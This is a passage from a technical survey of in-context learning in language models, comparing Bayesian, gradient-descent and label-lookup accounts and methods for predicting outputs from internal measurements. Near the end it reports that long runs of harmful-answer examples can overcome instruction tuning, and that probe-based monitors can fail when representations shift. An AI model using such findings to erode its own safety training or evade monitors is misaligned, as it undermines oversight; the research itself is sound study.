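If *sad* has a probability of 0.9 under the antonym task and 0.05 under the alternatives, its overall probability rises from 0.06 with no examples to 0.65 with five. On this account, the examples only raise the probability that the model assigns to the antonym task, and the model learns nothing about antonyms from them.

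Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models acquire in-context learning from training on ordinary documents. A document usually keeps to one underlying concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers the kind of document can better predict the rest of it, and the same inference would let it continue a list of famous people and their nationalities.

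But a list of examples jumps between subjects in ways that most documents don't. A list of people's nationalities might go from *German*, for Einstein, straight to *Mahatma Gandhi*, which a biography of Einstein would rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the concept the examples share in an idealised setting, where each document's concept sets the probabilities of moving between the hidden states that generate its tokens. As the number of examples grows, the accuracy of the model's most likely answer approaches the best possible, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. Longer examples help because the tokens in each input are evidence about the concept, as is the pairing of input and output. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that the demonstrated concept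 was one of those in training.

They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Adding examples did not help when all the training documents came from one concept, and the models failed on prompts from concepts they had not been trained on. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, did better than transformers. The theory therefore describes what a trained network computes and makes no particular claim about attention heads.

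### What random labels showed

If examples mainly identify a familiar task, wrong labels should do limited harm as long as the rest of the prompt still points to that task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing every demonstration's label with a random one from the task's label set. The experiments covered six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two inference methods, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With sixteen demonstrations, performance generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and by an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

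Other changes often reduced performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. When the demonstrations didn't pair texts with labels, the models performed about as well as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly using mappings they had learned in training, and that the demonstrations helped them locate these mappings.

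Min and colleagues' datasets had labels with ordinary meanings, such as *positive*, so a model could use those meanings without relying on how the prompt paired inputs with labels. This could not work for the parcel prompt, whose labels mean nothing outside it.

Even on such datasets, later work found that the pairings matter more than those averages suggest. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both accuracy and the log-probability of the right label in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Wherever ordinary demonstrations beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. In LLaMA-2 70B, they lowered the average log-probability by 0.51 nats on a sentiment task and 0.80 on classifying news by topic. The difference was often less clear in accuracy. The harm also grew with the number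 of demonstrations and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had used sixteen demonstrations in most tests and only one model above 20 billion parameters, but they too had found a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

The choice of examples matters as well. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when the demonstrations were chosen to resemble the query, random labels substantially lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested. This would happen if the model were looking up labels, because attention heads that attend to similar examples copy whatever labels follow them, including wrong ones.

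Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. The models had to learn these two people's styles from the prompt, though they may well have learned in training that people differ in style.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, which is identifying a known task from demonstrations even if their labels are wrong, from task learning, which is picking up a mapping that was not in the training data. In three model families, recognition alone gave useful performance but did not improve with model size or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared in larger models and kept improving as demonstrations were added. *Investigating the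 Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. The random-label results therefore show that recognition can account for much of a model's performance on familiar tasks, which gives some support to Xie and colleagues' Bayesian explanation, but they do not show that models can only recognize tasks.

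### Examples that contradict the weights

Reversing the sentiment labels in a prompt, so that *negative* follows praise and *positive* follows criticism, makes the examples conflict with what the model learned in training. A Bayesian learner should adapt eventually if it gives the reversed task any prior probability at all. Even with prior odds of one to a million, if each example were three times as likely under the reversed task as under the usual one, the reversed task would become more likely after thirteen examples.

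The models Kossen and colleagues tested learned reversed labels to well above chance, but their predictions levelled off at a lower confidence than with ordinary labels, even when demonstrations filled the prompt. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first and then stopped helping. With *A* and *B* as labels, both ways of assigning them were about equally easy to learn, so the difficulty came from the labels' usual meanings.

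Results from other studies differ on which models can follow reversed labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that the ability emerges with size, and that reversed labels lowered GPT-3 models' accuracy to chance but no further. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found no successful reversals in eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned reversed labels on the tasks tested, including two with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. The studies used different tasks and criteria for success, so they do not establish a minimum size.

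The plateau is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account than a failure with few examples would be. In the simple calculation, every consistent example multiplies the odds by the same factor, so confidence should keep rising. A model might treat later examples as partly repeating earlier ones, which would slow the rise, but this extra assumption needs its own evidence.

### The martingale test

A more general objection concerns data whose order carries no information, such as the results of repeated coin tosses. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with no preference about how often a treatment works and then sees it work once. The predicted probability that it works for the next patient is 2/3. The learner now invents a result for that patient by sampling from this prediction. If the invented result is a success, the prediction for the following patient rises to 3/4, and if it is a failure,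 the prediction falls to 1/2. The average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The invented patient has changed nothing on average, as it should, because it contained no new information. This is the martingale property.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, behave consistently with Bayesian inference. They gave each model lists of randomly generated values, had it continue them many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than those of a Bayesian reference model.

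With 50 yes-or-no values in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main check, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with more data than a Bayesian learner's would.

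Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, even allowing for small approximation errors. They acknowledge that their simple artificial data differ from ordinary language tasks. The results are strong evidence that the models did not treat the lists as a statistician would treat independent observations.

But a learner can apply Bayes' rule and still fail this test if it expects order to matter. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model infers a concept under the distribution of its training documents, where order does matter. In their artificial data, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. Their account could therefore hold even for a model that fails the martingale test, but it would predict less. If the theory doesn't restrict what the model expects of a document, it can accommodate almost any pattern of answers.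 Bayesian formulas can still help predict how behaviour changes with more examples, which is one purpose of the model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

### One gradient step as attention

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, measures the error on some examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can perform gradient descent during a single run on a prompt. It updates a much smaller model represented in its activations, while its own weights stay fixed.

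Let the small model predict *y* = *wx*, with a single weight *w*. Its squared error on the examples, and the gradient of that error, are

L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)²

dL/dw = −Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

One step of size η moves the weight against the gradient:

w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)xᵢ

If the starting weight *w₀* is zero, the prediction for a query *x* becomes

w₁x = Σ ηyᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This is an attention head without the softmax. The product *xᵢ·x* measures how well each example's key matches the query, and the head copies the value *ηyᵢ* in proportion to that match.

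With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the first example contributes 0.2 × 2 × (1 × 3) = 1.2 and the second contributes 0.2 × 4 × (2 × 3) = 4.8. The total is 6, the right answer for the rule *y* = 2*x*. Computing the weight first gives the same result, since *w₁* = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and 2 × 3 = 6.

The step size happens to be ideal for these two examples. With a step of 0.1, the prediction would be 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. A transformer can take the extra steps in later layers if each layer also replaces every *yᵢ* with the remaining error, *yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*.

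An ordinary attention head does not do this calculation exactly. With match scores of 3 and 6, a softmax would give the examples weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the head would average their values, 2 and 4, to about 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4, so other components would have to rescale the result to reach 6.

### What a transformer can do and what a language model does

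These derivations show that suitable weights exist. The best evidence on whether training finds them comes from transformers trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer of linear attention behaved much like the one they had built by hand. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained transformers matched different algorithms, including gradient descent and exact least squares, depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data.

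A language model's training text contains few lists of regression examples, and nothing in its training directly rewards it for implementing an optimiser. In 2023, Kossen and colleagues judged that the case that actual language models use general-purpose learning algorithms was still largely theoretical.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi made the objection in detail in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They argued that the earlier studies had trained models specifically to learn in context, and that the hand-built weights did not resemble those of real language models. They then compared putting demonstrations in LLaMA 7B's prompt with training the model on the same demonstrations by gradient descent. The order of the demonstrations affected the two methods differently, and the methods changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

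A defender of the theory can reply that this comparison tests only one version of it. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the construction above changes a small model held in activations, and the two need not produce similar outputs. But the small-model version makes few testable claims about a language model until someone specifies what the small model is and where its weights are represented.

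### Context as an implicit weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without Training*, relate context to weights in another way. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes a vector to an MLP, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for the query alone and *a* + *d* the output when demonstrations precede it. Leaving aside the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP, the demonstrations have the same effect as a change to *W*:

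W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (a·a)

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives *Wd*, which confirms the identity. For example, in one dimension, suppose *W* = 2 and the demonstrations raise the attention output from *a* = 3 to 4.5. The MLP then receives 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without demonstrations, it would receive the same input if *W* were 3, so the implicit update is +1.

The update ΔW describes the effect of the demonstrations on one query at one position, and the model's weights do not change. Another query generally needs a different ΔW, whereas training produces a single set of weights for every later input.

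The identity also holds for any *d*, as long as *a* is not zero. A matrix ΔW that reproduced the demonstrations' effect would therefore exist even if the demonstrations were irrelevant, or if the transformer had random weights and could not learn in context. Dherin and colleagues show that adding the context one token at a time gives a series of updates that have the form of gradient steps. But any series of changes can be written as gradient steps on losses chosen to produce those changes. The description would explain learning only if these losses measured something like the model's error on the demonstrations, and researchers would need to show this separately.

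A result that holds in any transformer cannot explain why only some transformers learn from examples. Gao and Gao's patch of every label token has the same limitation.

### Strategies that compete

Small transformers trained on known data allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can check which tasks a model has seen. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained such models on sequences from Markov chains, processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The models' predictions matched different strategies depending on how many chains they were trained on and for how long. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced these results in two-layer transformers and traced the circuits behind them.

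A short sequence shows how the two main strategies differ:

```
A B A B A C A
```

To predict what follows *A*, a model can count what has followed it so far. If *B* has followed it twice and *C* once, the estimated probability of *B* is 2/3. The model can also infer which chain from its training produced the sequence. Suppose there were two chains, equally common in training. In chain 1, *B* follows *A* 90 per cent of the time and *C* 10 per cent, and in chain 2 these figures are reversed. If the other transitions are equally likely in both, the sequence is 9 times as likely under chain 1 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). Chain 1 therefore has a probability of 0.9, and the predicted probability of *B* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

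Recognising a known chain takes less context than counting, but it can give wrong predictions for a new chain. If *B* follows *A* 70 per cent of the time in the new chain, the estimate from counting will approach 70 per cent as the sequence gets longer. A model that can only choose between the two known chains will assign almost all the probability to chain 1 and predict 90 per cent.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. An induction head does the counting by averaging the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The other circuit, which they call a task recognition head, first represents each neighbouring pair of states. It then averages these representations over the whole sequence into a single vector, which the second layer's MLP combines with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers replaced this vector with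 one from a sequence generated by another chain, the model's predictions followed the other chain.

Their linear decoders suggest that the vector represents the probability of each known chain given the sequence, rather than the sequence's transition frequencies. This is close to a literal implementation of the Bayesian theory in a model small enough to inspect.

The circuit a model used depended on the number of chains in its training data. With fewer than about 94, the model memorised them. With more, it first formed an induction head and could predict sequences from chains it had never seen. Further training could still replace this ability with memorisation, but Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this would not happen above about 7,000 chains.

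The first threshold seems to depend on which circuit develops faster. When the researchers slowed the development of the induction head during training, without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they supplied the identity of the chain, which makes memorising easier, the threshold rose about tenfold. Capacity probably sets the upper limit, since in a simplified model that limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the MLP that decodes it.

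Success on new chains does not by itself show which circuit a model uses, because in the simplified model the task recognition mechanism could also generalise if its vector was large enough and its training data diverse enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the broader point that the same benchmark ability can come from different mechanisms under different training distributions.

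Both strategies also fit a Bayesian description, in which a change of circuit is a change in the learner's prior. A learner whose prior covers only the chains in its training data will memorise, and one whose prior covers every chain the generating process could produce will generalise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a transformer's output as a weighted average of these two predictors, with weights that depend on how well each one fits the training data and how complex it is.

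These transformers have two layers and handle ten possible states, so the thresholds cannot be applied to language models. The mixture may still apply, because a language model's training data contains some tasks many times and others hardly at all. The model could plausibly recognise the common tasks and compute answers to the rare ones from the examples in the prompt.

### Predictions that could separate the theories

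The two theories often agree because Bayesian inference specifies which answer is best given the examples and some prior expectations, while gradient descent is one procedure for finding an answer. In the regression example, Bayesian inference with a flat prior on *w* gives the estimate Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/5 = 2, and so also predicts 6. Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of their larger trained transformers approached Bayesian estimates, so both descriptions can apply to the same network.

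Changing the examples can distinguish particular versions of the theories. If the second example is (3, 6) instead of (2, 4), the Bayesian estimate is still 2, but one gradient step of size 0.2 gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4 and a prediction of 12. A model that still outputs 6 is not taking a single step of fixed size. It could be taking several smaller steps or adjusting the step size to the examples, so the result would not rule out gradient descent in general.

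The order of the examples can also help distinguish between these explanations. Given the contradictory examples (1, 2) and (1, −2), a learner that starts at *w* = 0 and takes one gradient step on both together stays at 0 in either order. If it updates after each example with a step size of 0.5, it ends at −0.5 in the order given and at +0.5 in the reverse order, so the later example has more influence. Kossen and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, switching from ordinary to reversed labels partway through the prompt, or the reverse. After equal numbers of each, the models favoured the labelling they had seen last. This is evidence against a single step on all the examples and against a Bayesian learner that ignores order. It is consistent with one-at-a-time updates, but also with a Bayesian learner that expects the rule to change occasionally.

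Because behaviour leaves such alternatives open, tests of the model's activations are more decisive. If a model infers a task, some activation should represent the candidate tasks, and replacing it should change which one the model performs. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues and the function vectors of Todd and colleagues meet the second condition. However, a vector that contained a newly learned rule would also transfer between prompts, so those experiments don't show whether the model recognised the task or learned it from the examples.

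Evidence for label lookup cannot settle the matter either. When the starting weight is zero, a gradient step sums the examples' labels, weighted by how well their inputs match the query, which is roughly what the reader heads in Gao and Gao's circuit compute. Gradient descent differs from label lookup once the weight is nonzero, because each example then contributes its remaining error, *yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*, instead of its label. An example that the model already predicts correctly should therefore contribute almost nothing, however closely it resembles the query.

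Ye and colleagues' off-by-one circuit is the closest match to gradient descent in a pretrained model, since its heads transfer an error instead of an answer. But they do so in one pass, and the experiments do not show that the model weights the errors by how closely the inputs match or reduces them from layer to layer, as repeated gradient steps would.

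## Predicting outputs from internal measurements

Fitting a formula to a model's outputs is a weak test of the formula, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any data. Predicting outputs for prompts that weren't used in the fitting is a harder test, and success is stronger evidence the more those prompts differ from the ones used. Predicting behaviour that none of the examples in a prompt demonstrate is harder still. For example, it is easy to guess how a model will label a message after seeing twelve labelled complaints and compliments, but much harder to guess how it will answer a question about money after seeing twelve pieces of reckless medical advice.

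### A formula for the readers' attention

The lookup circuit that Gao and Gao describe is specific enough to yield a formula. It predicts *m*, the share of a reader head's attention at the final arrow that goes to labels of the query's class. To simplify the sum of exponentials by which the softmax divides, Gao and Gao assume that a position's score depends only on what kind of position it is:

- Each of the *n* labels that match the query's class has the score *L*.
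- Each of the *N* − *n* other labels has the score 0.
- The first token, which acts as the attention sink, has the score *S*.
- All the remaining positions together add *R* to the sum.

Setting one score to zero loses nothing, because adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. The matching labels then contribute *n*·exp(*L*) to the sum, the other labels contribute 1 each, and the sink contributes exp(*S*). The matching labels' share is

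m = n·exp(L) / [n·exp(L) + (N − n) + R + exp(S)]

*R* and exp(*S*) appear only as a sum, *C*, so measurements of *m* can determine *C* but not *R* or *S* separately. That leaves two constants to fit for each head, *L* and *C*.

Suppose a head has *L* = 1.5 and *C* = 20 (invented values). Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, one match among four labels gives an *m* of 4.48 / (4.48 + 3 + 20), or 0.16. With six matches among twelve labels, *m* is 26.9 / (26.9 + 6 + 20), or 0.51. With nine among eighteen, it is 40.3 / (40.3 + 9 + 20), or 0.58. When half the labels match, *m* grows with the length of the prompt because the labels' contributions increase while *C* stays the same.

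Gao and Gao acknowledge that the algebra is trivial. The empirical question is whether a head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes.

### Success with fewer labels, failure with longer prompts

Gao and Gao set the constants using prompts with twelve examples, divided equally among two, three, four or six classes. They then used the same constants to predict each head's attention in two other kinds of prompt. The errors in the table are differences between the predicted and measured shares of attention.

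| Prompts | Role | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve examples | Setting the constants | 127 of 140 heads within 0.1 | 124 of 125 heads within 0.1 |
| One label per class | Test | Median error 0.07 | Median error 0.04 |
| Eighteen examples | Test | Median error 0.15 | Median error 0.13 |

The formula was fairly accurate with one label per class, where 69 per cent of heads in Qwen3-4B and 83 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B were within 0.1 of the prediction. These percentages somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the analysis included any head that put at least 0.03 of its attention on labels, and a head that puts only a few hundredths of its attention on matching labels will be within 0.1 of almost any small prediction. The heads that focus most sharply on matching labels are a better test, since they put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on those labels when there are two classes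 and about 0.45 when there are six.

With eighteen examples, the formula failed to meet the criterion Gao and Gao had set, a median error below 0.07. The errors were about twice that, and the formula overestimated the attention of more than 90 per cent of heads.

Their attention measurements show why the prediction failed. If the sink supplies all 20 units of *C* in the invented example, its share of attention should fall from 0.38 with twelve labels to 0.29 with eighteen. But in the sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B, the sink's share was 0.34 to 0.36 at both lengths. The total share for matching labels was also nearly fixed. In one reader in layer 29, it was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine, so the additional labels mostly took attention from the existing ones. For this head, a prediction of no change would have been almost exactly right.

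Because the shares stay fixed, *C* cannot be a constant. In the invented example, it would have to rise from 20 to 30 to keep *m* at 0.51 as the prompt grew from twelve labels to eighteen. Gao and Gao do not know why the shares stay fixed. Among the twelve-example prompts, attention to matching labels grew as their number rose from two to six, but the growth levelled off. The fitted constants compensated for this levelling-off, so the failure could not be predicted from the good fit.

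### From attention to the answer

Even a perfect formula for *m* would not be enough to calculate the model's margin. The hypothetical head with twelve labels puts 0.51 of its attention on matching labels and 0.11 on the others, so it copies a mixture of both. Its effect on the margin depends on how strongly its output weights separate the two labels, what later heads and MLPs do with its output, and how much other heads lower the answer's score. Gao and Gao's prediction for ablating the seven largest direct contributors received only weak support.

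They also wrote down predictions before testing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They expected the 1.7-billion-parameter model to have a negative margin when the labels were meaningful words with their roles reversed, but the margin was +0.14 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. They expected the smallest model's margin with rare-word labels to be below 0.3 nats, but it was 0.62. They correctly predicted that larger models would follow reversed labels better, and that margin rose from −0.03 nats in the smallest model to +1.05 in the largest. However, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* had already reported this trend from behaviour alone, so predicting it did not require knowledge of the circuit.

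A more practical proposal is to check whether the model represents a class before writing a prompt that relies on it. In Gao and Gao's tests, linear probes at the arrow could identify a sentence's language by layer 8 and its topic or sentiment by layer 13. The model could learn labels for all three, but not for word parity or a word's third letter. Gao and Gao describe the link between representing a class and learning its labels as correlational.

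Training such a probe requires sentences whose classes are known, and anyone who has those can more simply put some of them in a prompt and count the correct answers. The probe's advantage is that it may show why a prompt fails. If the model's representation at the arrow doesn't contain the class, more examples probably won't help.

### Information that examples bring into use

A model can represent information without using it, so finding that information with a probe does not guarantee that the model will respond correctly to a prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which examples affected the use of information much more than its presence in the internal representations.

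Each puzzle in this preprint has a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid with a different fruit at each point. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps, so fruits next to each other in the list are neighbours on the map. It then gives a few pairs of fruits, such as *lime* and *fig*, in which the second is two places to the right of the first. The model has to apply the same move to a new fruit.

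Each demonstration in this study is a complete earlier puzzle with its answers. The fruits are in different places in each puzzle, so the model cannot copy answers from one to another. Demonstrations raised accuracy in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on five kinds of map. The gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations rose towards 32. Demonstrations helped even when their maps had a different shape from the query's map.

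Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the models had represented the map better. They averaged each fruit's activations over its appearances in the final puzzle's walk, and trained a linear probe to turn each average into a point *z* with two coordinates (four for one kind of map). The probe's estimate of the probability that fruits *u* and *v* are neighbours is

p(u, v) = σ(β − |zᵤ − zᵥ|²)

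Here σ converts log-odds into a probability and β is a constant learned in training. Fruits that are close together in the probe's coordinates therefore count as likely neighbours. The team scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of neighbours above a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours. Without any demonstrations, the probe scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its score stayed largely the same with up to 32 demonstrations.

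The location of the map in the residual stream did change. Probes trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations could not properly recover the map from prompts without them. The directions that carried the map overlapped less between prompts whose numbers of demonstrations differed more. The shift was nearly at right angles to the directions that had carried it before.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the information in the probe's directions, trained a new probe to find what remained, and repeated the process. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Relative to this control, erasing the map damaged predictions more when the prompt included demonstrations. They note that the control does not show the effect of erasing other information relevant to the task.

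The demonstrations therefore seem to make later layers rely more on a map the model had already built. The experiment does not establish that the map becomes usable because it moves to new directions. A monitor that measured only how well a probe could recover the map would predict roughly the same accuracy with 32 demonstrations as with none. A monitor trained on prompts of one length could also fail on prompts of another length just because the map had moved.

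### Examples and steering in one equation

Other researchers have modelled how the output changes with the number of examples, without analysing individual components. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues combined the effects of examples and steering in one equation.

Their main tests used five sets of statements, each associated with a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say each statement. The examples in the prompt gave the answers that fit the persona, and the query was a new statement. The equation for the persona's answer is

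log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The constant *b* is the log-odds without examples or steering, and *N* is the number of examples. The constants γ and α determine how quickly the examples take effect. The variable *m* is the strength of the steering vector, and each unit adds *a* to the log-odds.

If α were zero, every example would add the same amount to the log-odds, as in a simple application of Bayes' rule. A positive α makes later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues introduced α because earlier studies had found that predictions improve more slowly as examples accumulate, not because Bayes' rule requires it. As long as α is less than one, the log-odds still rise without limit, so the equation does not explain why confidence in reversed labels levelled off in the experiments by Kossen and colleagues.

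Suppose *b* = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5 (invented values). Without steering, the log-odds are −6 + 1.5√*N*. Four examples give −3, a probability of 5 per cent. Sixteen give 0, or 50 per cent, and 36 give +3, or 95 per cent. Most of the change comes in the middle of this range. The equation also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

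N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering with a strength of +1 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 9, and a strength of −1 moves it to 25. The same steering changes the output much more when the prompt is already close to the crossover. A strength of +1 raises the probability from 50 to 82 per cent at 16 examples, but only from 95 to 99 per cent at 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples. They fitted the constants with some steering strengths left out, then predicted the outputs at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 on average for probabilities and 0.97 for crossovers. The crossover correlations were 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The equation also predicted outputs for reversed sentiment labels (correlation 0.96) and, somewhat less well, for personas that the model was already inclined to adopt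 (0.87).

These were easier tests than the one that Gao and Gao's formula failed. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the fitting data usually included strengths just above and below the one being predicted, as well as every number of examples. The results therefore do not show whether constants fitted to short prompts would predict the outputs for long ones. The correlation can also be high when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual prompts, so it cannot reliably identify which prompt will change the model's answer.

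The constants come from the model's outputs, and the only internal quantity in the equation is the strength of the added vector. The results are therefore good evidence that the effects of examples and steering roughly add up in log-odds, but weaker evidence that the model holds a belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. They also don't show that examples and steering change the same activations. When Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, the vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from those computed without examples and had less effect than vectors of the same length computed without them.

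The pattern held only up to a certain steering strength, which differed between datasets. Beyond that strength, the probability moved back towards 50 per cent, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Bayesian and ordinary curves compared

A Bayesian equation may fit well simply because it is a smooth curve of about the right shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared theirs with curves that have no Bayesian interpretation. With one demonstrated task and one alternative, their equation for the probability of the next correct answer after *n* examples is

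p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₀P₀^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₀P₀^(Kn)]

Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and the alternative, and *P₁* and *P₀* are the probabilities that they give to each correct answer. The constant *K* allows an example to count for more or less than one step of evidence. When *K* is 1, the denominator is the probability of the examples so far, and the numerator is the probability of those examples followed by another correct answer.

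With *K* = 1, ρ₁ = 0.1, ρ₀ = 0.9, *P₁* = 0.9 and *P₀* = 0.3 (invented values), the predicted probability is 0.36 with no examples. It rises to 0.45 with one example, 0.60 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.84 with four, and levels off at 0.9 as more are added. Unlike the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, this one can therefore represent a model whose confidence stops rising well short of certainty.

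Arora and colleagues compared this equation with two power laws and a logistic curve. Some tests used small transformers they had trained on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues. Others used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the average measured probability. To test extrapolation, they fitted each equation to the first 5 per cent of each curve and used it to predict the rest.

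| Equation | Small models, fit | Small models, extrapolation | Gemma and Llama, fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The extrapolation results give the Bayesian equation its best support. Of the four equations, it predicted the unseen parts of the small models' curves best, although it had the largest error, by a tiny amount, when fitted to the complete curves. This advantage comes from models whose training documents matched the theory's assumptions unusually well. For the Gemma and Llama models, the table compares only the equations' fit, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they do not claim to have shown that the models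 perform it.

The Bayesian equation is attractive partly because its constants have meanings. Arora and colleagues fitted it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts with many examples of harmful answers or undesirable personas. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted prior for these behaviours, but the tuned model still came to favour them after enough examples. In the invented example, cutting the prior from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the predicted probability after four examples from 0.84 to 0.57, and about two more examples bring it back to 0.84.

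This interpretation would explain why long runs of examples can undo safety training. But when other curves fit equally well, a good fit cannot establish that instruction tuning changed a prior inside the model, and Arora and colleagues made no internal measurements. Equations like theirs are a useful baseline, because an internal measurement adds predictive value only if it improves on forecasts made from the outputs for a few short prompts.

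### Measuring a trait before the answer

All of these predictions concern tasks or personas that the prompt demonstrates. Predicting traits that it doesn't demonstrate, such as rudeness in response to an ordinary question, requires some way to measure the trait inside the model. Researchers often build a trait vector for this purpose. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes the steps for a Llama model, with the aim of helping people anticipate how a customised chatbot will behave:

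1. Write pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), one encouraging the trait and the other its opposite.
2. Have the model answer questions under both prompts, and have another model rate how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100.
3. Keep the answers that match their instructions, meaning those above 50 for the encouraging prompt and below 50 for the opposing one.
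4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the opposing group's average from the encouraging group's.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a similar procedure for 240 traits, generating instructions with a method Chen and colleagues had developed for their work on persona vectors. It produced 2,400 answers for each side of every trait and dropped traits whose ratings differed too little between the paired prompts.

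A researcher can then project a new activation onto the vector. Suppose the vector for rudeness has a length of 1, and the activation at the last token of a prompt projects onto it at 3.0, compared with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary prompts. At four standard deviations above average, the projection suggests that the answer will be rude, before the model has produced any of it. (These figures are invented.)

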